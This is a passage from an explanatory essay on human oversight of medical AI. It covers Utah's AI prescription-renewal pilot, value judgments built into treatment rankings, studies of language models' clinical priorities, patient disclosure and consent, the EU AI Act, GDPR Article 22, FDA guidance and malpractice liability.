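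The memo also cites an estimate that links about 125,000 American deaths a year to people not taking their medicines as prescribed. People stop for many reasons, including cost, side effects and forgetfulness, and faster renewals help only those who stopped because they couldn't get a renewal. After three months, the office said it did not yet have robust evidence of benefits.

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) learned of the pilot only after it had gone live. On 20 April, it asked the state to suspend the pilot immediately, in a letter signed by 11 of its 14 members. They wrote that every refill requires reassessing the dose, side effects, new interactions and whether the drug still works, and that patients who keep renewing without this reassessment may stay on an outdated treatment for years. Public Citizen (2026), a consumer advocacy group, made a similar argument in May. The American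 Medical Association's John Whyte had already warned that AI without physician input poses serious risks to patients and physicians.

State officials refused the next day. In the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026), they wrote that the pilot was operating safely because a physician reviewed every renewal. This is a good answer about the first phase, but the pilot is meant to test whether that review can stop. Their stronger point is that each phase must demonstrate consistent safety before the next begins. The value of that safeguard depends on how much a few hundred reviewed renewals can show about safety.

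Criticism has nevertheless changed the pilot. The state removed flecainide and butalbital, a sedative used in some headache tablets, from the list. In its May memo, the AI office proposed that Doctronic question patients on blood thinners about bleeding before each refill, and that these patients see a physician after about 90 days. It also wanted new users to be offered the choice of sharing their medical records, having a free telehealth appointment, or doing neither. A working group of the medical board now meets regularly with the office.

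### The name on the prescription

Every renewal carries a physician's name, and the office says in its FAQ that this puts an accountable practitioner behind every order. But in the signed agreement, the state promised not to enforce its unprofessional-conduct rules against a physician who relies on the AI, serves only as the named prescriber and never deals directly with the patient. In the final phase, that physician may never have seen the case. The tracing condition for meaningful human control requires someone to understand what the system can do and accept responsibility for its effects, and a physician's name on the renewal is poor evidence that the physician does either.

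The company is a more plausible party to hold liable. The agreement makes Doctronic fully responsible for monitoring and operating the system, and it leaves patients free to sue. Doctronic also has malpractice insurance that covers the AI. Yet its terms of service said that it "cannot be held liable for medical malpractice", and limited damages to $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The AI office called for Doctronic to remove the malpractice clause and exempt renewals from the limit. The office's FAQ now says that companies in the programme may not broadly disclaim liability for medical harm.

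### From renewals to new prescriptions

Doctronic's first term ran to October 2026, and according to the FAQ, the office decides whether to continue it. HealthDay's *AI Starts Writing Acne Prescriptions Without A Doctor’s Visit In One State* (2026) reported on 4 November that the state had kept the programme. Neither the FAQ nor the article mentions any group of drugs that has left the first phase.

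In January, Doctronic's founders were talking to officials in Texas, Arizona and Missouri. Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026) describes three more agreements in Utah, announced in October. August AI will renew prescriptions for adults in a stable condition, Expect Fitness will plan pelvic floor exercises, and Nolla Health will prescribe acne treatments. Bruce's *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* (2026) reports that two large health systems, Intermountain and University of Utah Health, have also signed on.

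Nolla's system goes further than Doctronic's because it issues new prescriptions. It scores the patient's acne from a scan of the face, combines the score with a medical history and chooses among eight creams and gels. A physician reviews prescriptions before they go out for only the first 100 patients. If the physician found no errors in those 100, the upper bound on the error rate would still be about 3%, but the likely side effects are redness, dryness and peeling, so a higher error rate may be tolerable. Nolla met the medical board before the state approved its pilot, and a physician chosen by the board will oversee the reviews.

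### Limits for a drug and limits for a patient

UpDoc, the insulin system that the FDA cleared in 2025, also acts without a clinician approving each step, but it stays within a target and limits that a clinician has set for the patient. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the clinician normally sets a morning blood sugar target of 90 to 130 mg/dL, but chooses 110 to 150 for a man who fears low blood sugar at night. At a reading of 140, the software might raise another patient's dose and leave his alone. Because the clinician chose the target with his fear in mind, his care takes account of it even though no human is in the loop for the daily dose.

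Doctronic's limits apply to drugs rather than individual patients. Once the company and the state decide that a blood pressure tablet is eligible, the same rules cover everyone who takes it. The procedure doesn't include asking the original prescriber, who may have authorised only three months of tablets so that the patient would have to come back for a check. An AI renewal could let the patient miss that check without anyone noticing that the prescriber had intended one.

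The systems also differ in how they would detect a mistake. A patient on insulin measures his blood sugar, so UpDoc's software soon gets evidence that a dose is wrong. Doctronic's software depends largely on what the patient reports, and people with high blood pressure usually can't feel it. UpDoc's authority is easier to justify, even though it changes doses and Doctronic only continues them, because a clinician has tailored UpDoc's limits to the patient and the software can measure the result.

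### The patient who doesn't wait

A patient whose tablets run out on a Saturday can use the Utah system to renew them in minutes for $4, without an appointment or time off work. This lets him act on a decision he has already made, to keep taking his medicine. Other potential benefits, according to anecdotal feedback to the AI office, are round-the-clock availability and support for several languages.

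A patient who renews a prescription this way may lose the chance to discuss something else. Straight Arrow News' *Paging Dr. Algorithm* quotes Daniel Aaron, a physician and legal scholar at the University of Utah, who gives the example of a patient mentioning a headache or a rash at a renewal visit. A clinician would consider whether the drug or something else was the cause. Doctronic's software asks about side effects, so it could catch a rash, but its questions start from the drug and the condition it treats. A man who has been losing weight without trying may not connect this with his blood pressure tablets, and so may not mention it, but a doctor who knows him might notice it during a visit.

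Whether patients come out ahead depends on what they would have done otherwise. Let $q$ be the share of users who would have gone without their medicine, and $B$ the benefit to each of getting it. Let $r$ be the share who would have had a proper consultation, $m$ the chance that it would have revealed an important problem, and $S$ the harm of missing that problem. Users who would have had a renewal from a queue, with no conversation, gain or lose little. The service then does more good than harm if

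$$qB > rmS.$$

With invented values of $r = 0.3$, $m = 0.02$ and $S = 10B$, the right side is $0.06B$. The service helps overall if 10% of its users would otherwise have gone without medicine, but not if 5% would have. The AI office acknowledges that it doesn't know how patients who choose Doctronic differ from others. Asking these patients what they would have done without the service would therefore be as informative as a few hundred more physician reviews.

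### The physician who sees the rest

If the five-month rates held in the final phase, physicians would see 280 escalated cases in every 1,000 requests. They would also review 36 to 72 of the other 720, after the prescription had gone out. Suppose 1% of those 720 renewals, about seven, were serious errors. On average, the sample would include fewer than one of these errors, so it would not protect most of the affected patients. Over many months, sampling could still show whether the error rate was rising.

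A physician keeps real power over the escalated cases. She has no recommendation to renew to overcome, because the software hasn't made one, and her decision determines what the patient gets. But she no longer chooses which patients need her attention. The AI office has said that making the software less overcautious could eventually improve access, and any such change would also change which patients reach her. The man who is losing weight would reach her only if he mentioned it or if his renewal happened to be in the sample. If it was sampled and he hadn't mentioned the weight loss, the record of his answers would give her no reason to call him.

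## What patients can know, choose and contest

A patient who renews a prescription through Doctronic knows that software is handling it, but one whose oncologist consults a program that ranks cancer treatments may not know the program exists. Even if he does, he probably doesn't know which definition of a good result its ranking depends on.

### The values inside a ranking

McDougall (2019), in *Computer knows best?*, made this argument about Watson for Oncology, an IBM system that cancer specialists in New York had helped to train. It sorted treatments into green, amber and red groups and ranked them by how long patients survived free of disease. Doctors could also look up side effects, but the ranking put length of life first. McDougall objected that some patients would give up months of life to avoid being ill from treatment, so the ranking reflects a value they don't hold. She added that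 a ranked list looks like the answer to a medical question, so doctor and patient may not notice that it depends on a value judgment. She rejected the reply that they can discuss the patient's priorities once they have the list, arguing that the patient's values should determine the ranking from the start.

An invented example shows how much can depend on this. With treatment A, 70% of patients survive and 60% have serious side effects. With treatment B, 62% survive and 15% have serious side effects. The software gives each treatment a score:

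$$\text{score} = \text{survival} - w \times \text{serious side effects}.$$

The weight $w$ represents how bad serious side effects are compared with death. Treatment A scores $0.70 - 0.60w$ and treatment B scores $0.62 - 0.15w$, so A ranks first if $w$ is below $0.08/0.45$, or about 0.18, and B ranks first if it is above that. Among 100 patients, A would save eight more lives than B but cause 45 more cases of serious side effects, or between five and six extra cases for each extra survivor. A patient who would accept ten extra cases per extra survivor should choose A, and one who would accept only three should choose B. If the software shows only the top treatment and the doctor follows it, whoever set $w$ has made the patient's choice. Someone who ranks treatments by survival alone has also set $w$, at zero.

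Di Nucci's *Should we be afraid of medical AI?* replied with three objections. He argued that Watson was machine learning rather than AI, and that calling it AI made it sound more threatening. This matters little here, since the ranking needs a $w$ whatever the software is called. He also argued that software with enough data could take account of patients' wishes better than overworked oncologists do. McDougall had similar hopes for "value-flexible" systems, which would rank treatments by each patient's own priorities. In *No we shouldn't be afraid of medical AI* (2019), she answered that she had described opportunities as well as risks. Di Nucci's best objection is that Watson only gives advice, and the doctor and patient still decide. Doctors have always presented options in some order, so if ranked lists put pressure on patients, that problem existed before the software.

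The distinction between advice and decisions works well for the percentages in the example, which are evidence the patient can weigh as he likes. But no amount of evidence about the treatments determines $w$. Di Nucci worried that including the patient's point of view would make Watson's advice "not purely medical", but a ranking with $w = 0$ isn't purely medical either. The software could address much of both authors' concern by reporting the percentages and the point at which the ranking changes. The patient would then only have to say whether six cases of serious side effects are too many for one extra survivor.

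Some patients' values can't be expressed as a single weight. *AI and the need for justification (to the patient)* describes Alice, who would put up with chemotherapy to see her granddaughter. Her doctor, Bob, thinks chemotherapy suits her, but software trained to maximise life-years might recommend palliative care if it estimated that chemotherapy would not keep her alive long enough. To decide whether to follow the recommendation, Bob and Alice need to know the software's estimate of how long she would live as well as what it optimises.

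### The priorities of language models

Nobody types a $w$ into a language model, so researchers have to infer its priorities from its choices. Chandak, Alkin and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Share Your Doctor's Priorities?*, gave 12 models and 25 American physicians 50 written dilemmas, each with two medically reasonable options. In one, the doctor must decide whether to hold a psychiatric patient in hospital against the patient's will. For each option, the researchers recorded whether it promoted or violated four values: autonomy, acting in the patient's interest, avoiding harm and justice. If $\Delta_v$ is the difference between the two options on value $v$, and $p$ is the probability of choosing the first option, they estimated weights $w_v$ from

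$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \sum_v w_v \Delta_v$$

and converted the weights into shares that add up to 100%.

Autonomy got 43.7% of the weight in the physicians' pooled choices. In four models (GPT 5.2, Grok 4, Kimi K2 and Perplexity's Sonar Pro) it got between 6.1% and 12.8%. The other eight models were no further from the pooled profile than individual physicians were.

The shares are less precise than their decimal places imply. When other physicians relabelled the options, only six of the 12 models kept the same top value, although GPT 5.2, Grok 4 and Sonar Pro remained the furthest from the panel. The panel members were volunteers, mostly from academic hospitals, who answered as physicians, so a model that matches them may still not weigh autonomy as patients would.

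The models were also consistent. Most gave the same recommendation at least nine times out of ten in the large majority of cases, even though no more than 70% of the physicians chose the same option in 24 of the 50 dilemmas. An individual doctor would probably be consistent too, so consistency isn't a fault in itself. But a patient who dislikes one doctor's priorities can see another doctor. If a health system installs one model everywhere, a patient who sees a second doctor may get the same advice.

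Stating a preference might solve the problem if it affected the model's advice. *The Value Sensitivity Gap* (Basu, 2026) tested four models on one cancer case and one heart case. It added statements of patient values, such as preferring quality of life to length of life, and asked each model to rate how aggressive its recommendation was from 1 to 5. The responses acknowledged the patient's values every time, but the ratings moved by only 0.5 to 1.1 points on average. This is a pilot, with two cases and models rating their own recommendations. A small change may also be correct when the medical reasons strongly favour one option. Still, patients can't conclude that their wishes affected the advice just because the model acknowledged them.

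### Whether doctors should disclose their use of AI

A patient can't ask how software weighs side effects if he doesn't know that it ranked his treatments. Hatherley (2024) writes in *Are clinicians ethically obligated to disclose their use of medical machine learning* that ethicists usually think doctors have a duty to tell him. Hatherley disagrees, at least for decision support that stops learning once it is in use, and criticises four arguments for the duty.

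One argument for telling patients when AI is used in their care appeals to risk. A system can perform worse in a new hospital than it did in testing, or worse for some ethnic groups, so patients should be able to decide whether to accept that risk. Hatherley answers that hospitals should fix such a system, limit its role or stop using it, because asking patients to accept the risk shifts responsibility away from the hospitals, regulators and developers who could reduce it. He adds that nobody requires doctors to disclose their own unconscious biases.

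Thomas Ploug and Søren Holm argue instead that patients have a right to refuse AI because of reasonable fears about its effects on society, such as a few companies monopolising diagnosis. Patients can exercise that right only if they know AI is being used. Hatherley thinks this argument would justify too many refusals. Patients also have reasonable fears about managed care, in which insurers control costs by limiting treatment, but those fears don't give them a right to opt out of it.

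Jessica Findley and colleagues argue from informed consent that if many patients would change their decision on learning that AI was involved, the information is relevant and doctors should disclose it. Hatherley offers the counterexample of a homophobic society, where many patients would change their decision on learning that their doctor was gay, but the doctor would have no duty to tell them. Hatherley also borrows a comparison from the legal scholar I. Glenn Cohen, who points out that doctors rely on vague memories of lectures and experience with their last 30 patients without mentioning either.

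The fourth argument is that software can bring in values the patient doesn't share. Hatherley replies that textbooks do this too, and that the threat is negligible "so long as the clinician knows what values have been embedded" and discusses the options properly. Few clinicians could know a language model's values, given that Chandak and colleagues needed 50 dilemmas and a statistical model to estimate its priorities.

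Hatherley is most convincing about bare disclosure, such as "We use AI in your care." This gives a patient almost nothing to act on, and a hospital with a bad tool could later point out that it had told the patient. Yu (2026), in *Preventive governance for patient‐centred medical AI*, asks for fuller disclosure, including where AI enters the care pathway, which decisions it can influence and which remain under human control.

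Another reason to tell patients is that they may have information the software lacks. If the woman in Nevada had been well enough to talk, and someone had told her that a sepsis alert was the reason for the fluids, she could have said she was on dialysis. This supports telling patients about AI outputs that could change the care they are offered, but gives little reason to mention software that only sharpens an MRI image.

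### California's disclosure law

The California Legislature's *AB-3030 Health care services* (2024) applies when hospitals, clinics and doctors' offices use generative AI to produce messages about a patient's clinical information. Each message must include a notice that AI generated it and instructions for reaching a person. The law took effect on 1 January 2025, according to the National Law Review. But these requirements don't apply if a human healthcare provider reviews the message before the patient gets it, according to Legalfina's *Section § 1339.75*.

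The exemption assumes that review makes the message the clinician's own. This is reasonable when she checks it carefully, because the patient then has someone who can answer for what it says. The exemption also gives clinics a reason to check their drafts, and patients would probably stop reading a notice that appeared on every message. But a reviewed message can still be unsafe, and a clinician working through a long queue may approve a draft with little or no checking. Suppose that 5% of drafts contain a serious error and that reviewers catch 58% of them, roughly the share of errors that physicians caught in the last block of the heart-sound experiment. Of 1,000 messages, 21 would reach patients with a serious error and no sign that software had written them. The 5% is invented, and clinicians may be better at checking prose than heart sounds.

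The law also covers only messages, not decisions. If an AI score determines that one radiologist instead of two will read a woman's mammogram, the law doesn't require anyone to tell her. A doctor who explains a language model's treatment recommendation in her own words probably doesn't have to mention the model either.

### Refusing AI

Yu writes that a right to refuse is meaningful "only when a clinically reasonable alternative exists". For women in the EDITH screening trial, ordinary double reading is such an alternative. A patient whose only alternative is a six-month wait can't safely use that right.

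Hatherley objects that hospitals would have to maintain parallel systems, which could take money from other care. The cost depends on the tool. In the MASAI trial, AI-supported reading took about 1,116 human readings per 1,000 mammograms, compared with 2,000 for double reading. If 5% of women refused AI, a programme of this kind would need

$$0.95 \times 1{,}116 + 0.05 \times 2{,}000 \approx 1{,}160$$

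readings, only 4% more than if nobody refused. If half of them refused, it would need 40% more. But when machine learning is part of an MRI scanner, even one refusal could require a second scanner. Ploug and Holm suggest that patients in such cases could ask for less use of AI instead of none. This would work if, for example, the scanner used it to produce the image and a radiologist interpreted the image unaided.

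Patients who can refuse AI also need a good alternative. If endoscopists lose skill by working with polyp-detection software, a patient who refuses the software gets a worse examination than he would have had before the hospital bought it. Some patients can't refuse at all. Yu points to emergencies, where asking could cause a dangerous delay, and to unconscious patients, for whom someone else must decide. An adolescent and her parents may also disagree about whether to accept AI.

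### Contesting a decision

Patients who don't want a treatment that software recommends can refuse it, but refusal doesn't help patients who are denied a treatment because of the software. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?*, a 2024 article in a bioethics journal, gives the example of programs that predict whether a patient will misuse opioids. A high score can lead a doctor to deny pain relief to someone who needs it.

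Suppose a man with severe back pain gets a high risk score for opioid misuse because three doctors have prescribed him opioids in a year, when he only changed doctors because he moved house twice. To contest the score, he first has to know that it exists and what went into it. He may then find a mistake, such as another patient's prescription, which a clinic could correct in minutes. If the record is accurate, he has to argue that it misrepresents him, and he needs a clinician who will listen before deciding how much the score matters. He might also think that the clinic's cut-off is too strict because it leaves too many people in pain for each case of misuse it prevents, but his doctor may have no power to change it, even if she agrees.

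Yu says that patients should be able to question a recommendation, ask for clarification and obtain human review or a further assessment. The man in pain would need that review within days, from someone with the authority to prescribe. The reviewer should probably hear his history before seeing the score, because otherwise she may read the history as confirming the score.

Computer scientists study a related problem called recourse, designing explanations that tell a person what would have to change for an algorithm to give a different result. Ji (2026) objects in *The Illusion of Opting in AI-Mediated Consequential Decisions* that recourse usually starts after someone has fixed the goal. Telling a man who has already had three prescribers that his score would have been lower with one doesn't help him, nor does it let him question whether the clinic should rely on the score at all.

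### What the public wants

Townsend, Hodge and colleagues (2025), in *Cautious optimism*, collected interviews and long questionnaires from 20 people in Britain in late 2024. They chose participants to get a wide range of views, and 17 of the 20 said they belonged to at least one minority or marginalised group. The participants were cautiously optimistic about medical AI, but all had concerns. These included loss of autonomy, worse care, discrimination, threats to privacy and a lack of explanation. Some feared that people with disabilities, limited English or little technical skill would find it harder to get care. Participants thought several parties shared responsibility for preventing such harm, but that regulators bore most of it.

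A sample like this can show what people worry about but not how common each worry is. The interviews were also about harm, and the researchers explained "sociotechnical harm" to participants, so it isn't surprising that everyone raised some harms. The researchers used DAISY, a system they had helped develop, as an example. It collects emergency patients' symptoms and vital signs and suggests next steps for a clinician to approve. Participants might have had different concerns about software that acts without approval.

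People may want explanations less than experts assume. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* cites van der Veer and colleagues, who found that people valued explanations of AI less in health care than in other fields, especially if providing them made the AI less accurate. The article warns against concluding that explanations don't matter to patients. A patient may not want a technical account of how the software reached a diagnosis, but he may want to know that experts labelled its training data, or that its designers preferred false alarms to missed disease. He would also learn something about $w$ from the designers' preference.

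### Patients who consult AI themselves

Many patients now ask a chatbot about their symptoms before they see a doctor, or instead of seeing one. They know they are using AI, and they can ignore its advice. But they are then the only humans in the loop, and they have little medical knowledge to help them spot errors.

A study published in Nature Medicine in August 2026 tested how an AI tool's plain-language explanations of its reasoning affected people's judgments of skin conditions. Nearly 800 people took part, from members of the public to primary care physicians. Among laypeople, the explanations improved diagnostic accuracy by about 13% when the AI was right and reduced it by about 21% when it was wrong. Physicians' accuracy held steady even when the AI was wrong, while medical students deferred to its mistakes more than experienced doctors did. Lead author Orson Xu, who describes the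 study in Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient*, suggests that doctors can check an explanation against what they already know, whereas laypeople may treat it as further evidence for the diagnosis.

If both figures are percentage points from the same baseline, the explanations help laypeople on average when the AI's accuracy $a$ satisfies

$$13a > 21(1-a),$$

which means an accuracy above about 62%. A good tool could easily exceed that. But if talking a patient out of a correct answer does five times as much harm as giving him one does good, the AI would have to be right 89% of the time. This could happen if the wrong answer persuades him that a melanoma is a harmless mole.

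People, even physicians, also deferred more to the AI when they saw its recommendation before forming their own view. This supports letting people think first more strongly than the heart-sound experiment did, though the tasks were different and deferring less only helps when the AI is wrong.

People can also reach wrong conclusions with accurate software. In a randomised study published in Nature Medicine in February 2026, Andrew Bean and colleagues gave 1,298 people in Britain descriptions of medical problems and asked what might be wrong and what kind of care to seek. Some used one of three language models, and the rest used whatever source they normally would. On their own, the models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases. People using them did so in fewer than 34.5%, and were no better than the comparison group at this or at choosing the right kind of care. The gap is large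 enough to make a model's score on written cases a poor guide to what a patient will get from it, even though the models are now old and people describing their own pain may give more useful details than people working from a script.

Columbia's article is mostly about patients who arrive convinced of a wrong diagnosis, so that the doctor has to change their minds as well as find out what is wrong. This is a real problem, but patients can also arrive with a correct idea that the doctor has missed. In the Kenyan trial, clinicians ignored much of the AI advice that a panel of physicians considered sound. A patient who had seen similar advice could at least have asked about it. For someone who can't get an appointment, the realistic alternative to a chatbot may be a web search or nothing. Xu would like health AI to help patients arrive with what they have noticed, what remains uncertain and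 what they want to ask, rather than with a conclusion. He also wants it to warn users clearly when they shouldn't rely on its answer.

### Patients as "fellow workers"

In ordinary shared decision-making, the doctor supplies the evidence and the patient supplies preferences. *What Are Humans Doing in the Loop?* argues that when the doctor uses AI, the patient should also help interpret its output. The patient can say that the output doesn't fit what he knows about his body, or ask why the doctor believes it. The paper takes its term for this role, "fellow workers", from the philosopher Onora O'Neill's reading of Kant, in which reasoning means offering others reasons they can question and taking their questions seriously.

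The article argues that such questions could reduce automation bias. A doctor who expects her patient to ask why she agrees with the software has to find a reason of her own. Patients could also help design the tools. In one study the article cites, a clinician testing a decision aid doubted that patients could grasp "uncertainty", a doubt the designers could have settled by asking patients.

The article considers the objection that co-reasoning is too ambitious because some patients have a limited capacity to decide for themselves. It answers that co-reasoning has to fit in with other aims, such as efficiency. It responds to the complaint that the proposal is vague by arguing that a screening appointment and a decision about surgery need different arrangements. It also argues that patients would not become responsible for bad outcomes, because inviting someone to give reasons is different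 from blaming him for the result. That distinction is sound in theory, but a patient who failed to ask the right question may still blame himself.

A more serious problem is that nobody has shown that patients' questions reduce automation bias. The article reports that attempts to make clinicians more accountable have done little to reduce it. It expresses hope that a conversation will work better than a rule, which is possible, but the skin study suggests that the conversation could also make things worse. If the AI's explanation is fluent but wrong, it may convince the patient, and the doctor may take the patient's agreement as a reason to stop looking. It might be safer for the patient to describe his symptoms and worries before he or the doctor sees the AI's output.

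Researchers could test this with simulated patients and planted errors, as in the trials of ChatGPT's advice to physicians. In randomly chosen consultations, the patient would ask why the doctor agreed with the AI. The proposal would be worth adopting if the question led doctors to reject more wrong outputs without rejecting more correct ones.

Even if it works, the benefit may go mainly to patients who are confident enough to question a doctor. Yu similarly argues that rights in general are hardest to use for the people who stand to gain most from them. A patient choosing between treatments A and B has days to ask questions, and a relative can help. A patient in septic shock can't ask anything, so she depends on a nurse who is free to ask for her.

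## The duty to oversee in law, and who answers for errors

A nurse can speak up for a patient in septic shock only if her employer lets her act on what she knows. The European Union's AI Act, a 2024 regulation that covers many industries, will soon make part of this a legal duty for employers. It sets out what a person overseeing a high-risk AI system must be able to do and what her employer must do to support her.

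### What Article 14 asks for

Article 14 of the Act binds the provider, the company that puts the system on the market. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, which gives the text as of July 2026, the provider must supply the system in a form that enables the people overseeing it to:

- understand what it can and can't do, and monitor it well enough to detect malfunctions
- stay aware of automation bias
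- interpret its output correctly
- decide not to use it in a particular case, or disregard, override or reverse its output
- intervene in its operation or stop it safely.

An engineer can build an override or a stop button, but the other abilities depend on the overseer as much as on the product. Physicians in the heart-sound experiment could override the AI, but most never noticed that it was failing.

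The Act requires only awareness of automation bias. In *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, Laux and Ruschemeier examine how unevenly the Act divides responsibility for this bias between providers and deployers (the hospitals and other organisations that use a system). A provider could perhaps comply by putting a warning in the manual, but the hospital controls causes that probably matter more, such as how many cases a reviewer has to get through in an hour. Awareness alone may not achieve much either, since the physicians in Pakistan who followed errors planted in ChatGPT's output had just had 20 hours of training in AI.

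The European Commission's *Article 26* sets out the hospital's own duties. The hospital must assign oversight to people who have "the necessary competence, training and authority, as well as the necessary support", and it must monitor the system. If it has reason to think the system presents a risk, it must stop using the system and inform the provider and the authorities without undue delay.

The American nurses lacked the authority that Article 26 requires an overseer to have. Melissa Beebe, for example, needed a physician's approval to override a sepsis alert. A European hospital with the same rule could still comply by naming a physician as the overseer, because the Act doesn't require the hospital to give that authority to the person who acts on the alert. A nurse in Beebe's position would therefore be no better off under the Act.

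Article 26 doesn't mention time for oversight. The "support" it requires might include time, but the article also leaves hospitals free to organise their own resources. A physician who has four hours to review 200 recommendations gets 72 seconds for each, however competent and well trained she is. Paperwork may also replace oversight. IAPP's *EU AI Act deployer evidence gaps SMEs will miss* reports that companies preparing for the Act tend to point to an organisational chart and assume this is enough.

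Hospitals don't have to comply yet, because the Digital Omnibus on AI, an amending regulation that entered into force on 27 July 2026, postponed these duties. Taylor Wessing's *AI-enabled medical devices and IVDs confirmed as high-risk* explains that medical devices containing AI stay within the high-risk rules. The starting date for these devices moved from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028, according to FEDIL, a Luxembourg business federation. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives an earlier date, 2 December 2027, for systems that the Act lists by their use. That list includes software for triaging emergency patients, so an emergency department's triage software could come under the rules eight months before the software that reads its scans. Systems already on the market by the relevant date stay outside the rules until their design changes significantly.

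### The patient's right to a human

Article 14 protects patients without giving them rights they can invoke, but Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's privacy law, does give them such rights. People have a right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them, according to GDPR.eu's *Art. 22 GDPR*. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or made with the person's explicit consent. Even when an organisation relies on a contract or consent, the person can obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision, according to GDPR-Text. If the decision uses health data, the organisation also needs explicit consent or a law that serves a substantial public interest.

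The man denied pain relief because of an opioid risk score needs these three things, but he may not be entitled to them, because Article 22 covers only decisions based "solely" on automated processing. If a doctor signed the refusal, the clinic can say that the decision wasn't solely automated. An organisation could therefore avoid Article 22 by adding a nominal reviewer.

Regulators and courts have tried to prevent this. European data protection authorities say in their guidelines that a token gesture doesn't count and the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice went further in a case about SCHUFA, a German credit agency. It held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on the score. By the same reasoning, an opioid score might count as the decision in a clinic that expects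 its doctors to follow it, though the case concerned loans. Britain has replaced Article 22 with four articles of its own, as Eduverse's *Automated individual decision-making* notes, and their test is whether human involvement in the decision was meaningful.

### The American test

The EU requires human oversight on top of its ordinary rules for medical devices. In the United States, a clinician's ability to check the software can be a reason to exempt it from medical device rules.

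A 2016 law excludes some decision support software from the definition of a medical device, so developers can sell it without FDA review. The FDA's January 2026 guidance, *Clinical Decision Support Software*, explains the four conditions for this exclusion. The software must not analyse medical images or signals. It must work from ordinary medical information, such as symptoms, test results and guidelines. It must support a health professional's judgement without replacing or directing it. And it must enable her to "independently review the basis" of each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

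Mammogram readers, polyp detectors and the AI stethoscope remain under FDA regulation because of the condition about images and signals, no matter how much a clinician can review. The condition about independent review is harder for many risk scores and language models to meet. The FDA recommends that developers describe in plain language how the software works, what data it relies on and how it performed in validation. The output should also flag missing or unexpected patient data.

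Software for time-critical decisions can't qualify, because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review its reasoning. The guidance treats a tool that predicts a patient's future risk of heart disease more leniently than one that predicts a cardiovascular event in the next 24 hours, which remains a device. By this standard, Duke's tool, which estimates the chance of sepsis within four hours, would presumably be a device too. But the FDA still hasn't defined "time-critical", according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

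The FDA is right that review takes time, but the test covers only part of what a clinician needs. The family doctor whose practice required her to prescribe a statin had no trouble reviewing the basis of the risk estimate, and she found the flaw in it. Software like hers could fall outside device regulation because she can check it, even though her employer doesn't let her act on what she finds. The test also concerns what the developer intends the software to enable, and it doesn't require anyone to measure whether clinicians actually review the recommendations or catch the wrong ones.

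The FDA also says it won't enforce device rules against a tool that offers a single recommendation, provided that only one option is clinically appropriate and the tool meets the other conditions. This gives software some influence over what counts as a choice, because someone has to judge that only one option is appropriate. Guidelines left the choice of treatment open for the patient with a blood clot who feared bleeding, and a tool that offered only blood thinners would have hidden that.

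### Examining software as if it were a physician

Language models fit these rules badly because users can ask them almost anything. On 18 August 2026, the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI. It suggests assessing competence in a way "inspired at a high level by how physicians are trained and evaluated", according to the FDA's announcement. The agency has traditionally tested software on a representative sample of inputs and outputs. *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (Eglovitch, 2026) quotes passages from the paper saying that the range may be too large for that to be practical with generative AI. Medical schools have the same problem, since they can't test a student on every patient she might meet.

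Innolitics' *FDA Releases Generative AI Medical Device Discussion Paper* (2026) describes how the assessment might work. The developer would first test the finished product, not just the language model inside it, on up to ten kinds of competence. These include recognising emergencies, admitting uncertainty, calculating doses and performing equally well for different groups of patients. Sending everyone to the emergency department would count as a failure, as would sending too few people. The developer would then confirm the results in more realistic conditions, perhaps by running the software on past cases, running it silently alongside real care, or conducting a prospective study. Where a question has no single correct answer, the FDA might compare the software with a panel of clinicians or a typical clinician.

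How much evidence the FDA expects would depend on how independently the software acts and how bad the consequences of a wrong output could be. Software that autonomously prescribes antibiotics for a confirmed strep throat would carry less risk than software that autonomously starts clot-dissolving treatment for a stroke. Software that tells someone with chest pain whether to go to hospital would rank as high risk even though it only gives information, and adding "talk to your doctor" wouldn't lower the ranking.

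The scale for independence runs from giving information, through acting under a clinician's supervision, to full autonomy. *Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) explains that the scale assumes errors become more likely to cause harm as oversight decreases. This holds if the supervisor catches errors. If her review is nominal, supervised software is about as risky as autonomous software, but the FDA might require less evidence for it. The FDA could address this by asking developers to show how many errors supervisors catch, and how many correct outputs they overturn, under a realistic workload.

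The agency also asks whether it should accept more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Innolitics, which helps companies get their products through FDA review, is enthusiastic about this idea and considers it the most important in the paper. Lenz notes that the FDA has suggested such trades before but has been reluctant to make them. This trade would make sense for faults that appear only in use, but the first patients would bear more of the risk, and the monitoring would have to detect harm quickly enough to protect later patients.

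None of this is policy. The FDA took comments until 19 October 2026, and its paper leaves open whether the agency would need new legal powers. Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026) warns that formal rules could be months or years away. The FDA published a similar discussion paper on AI devices in 2019 and issued the main guidance years later.

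A medical licence certifies a physician's competence, and a board can revoke it if she practises badly. Her patients can also sue her. Software that passed the licensing examination would have no licence or money of its own to lose. In the week the paper came out, Owens reported that the question of who would be liable for AI errors remained "largely unaddressed".

### Following a wrong output and overriding a right one

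To win an American malpractice case, a patient generally has to show that the clinician fell below the standard of care (roughly, what a competent colleague would have done) and that this caused harm. The legal scholars W. Nicholson Price, Sara Gerke and I. Glenn Cohen applied this test to AI recommendations in JAMA in 2019. The table lists the cases in which the patient is harmed.

| What the AI recommends | What the clinician does | Is she likely to be liable? |
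|---|---|---|
| Standard care, which is right for this patient | Overrides it | Yes |
| Standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | No |
| Non-standard care, which is right for this patient | Overrides it | No |
| Non-standard care, which is wrong for this patient | Follows it | Yes |

In every row, her liability depends on whether she gave standard care, regardless of the AI's advice. This encourages clinicians to use AI only to confirm what they would have done anyway, as the paper on intensive care for newborns and children predicted.

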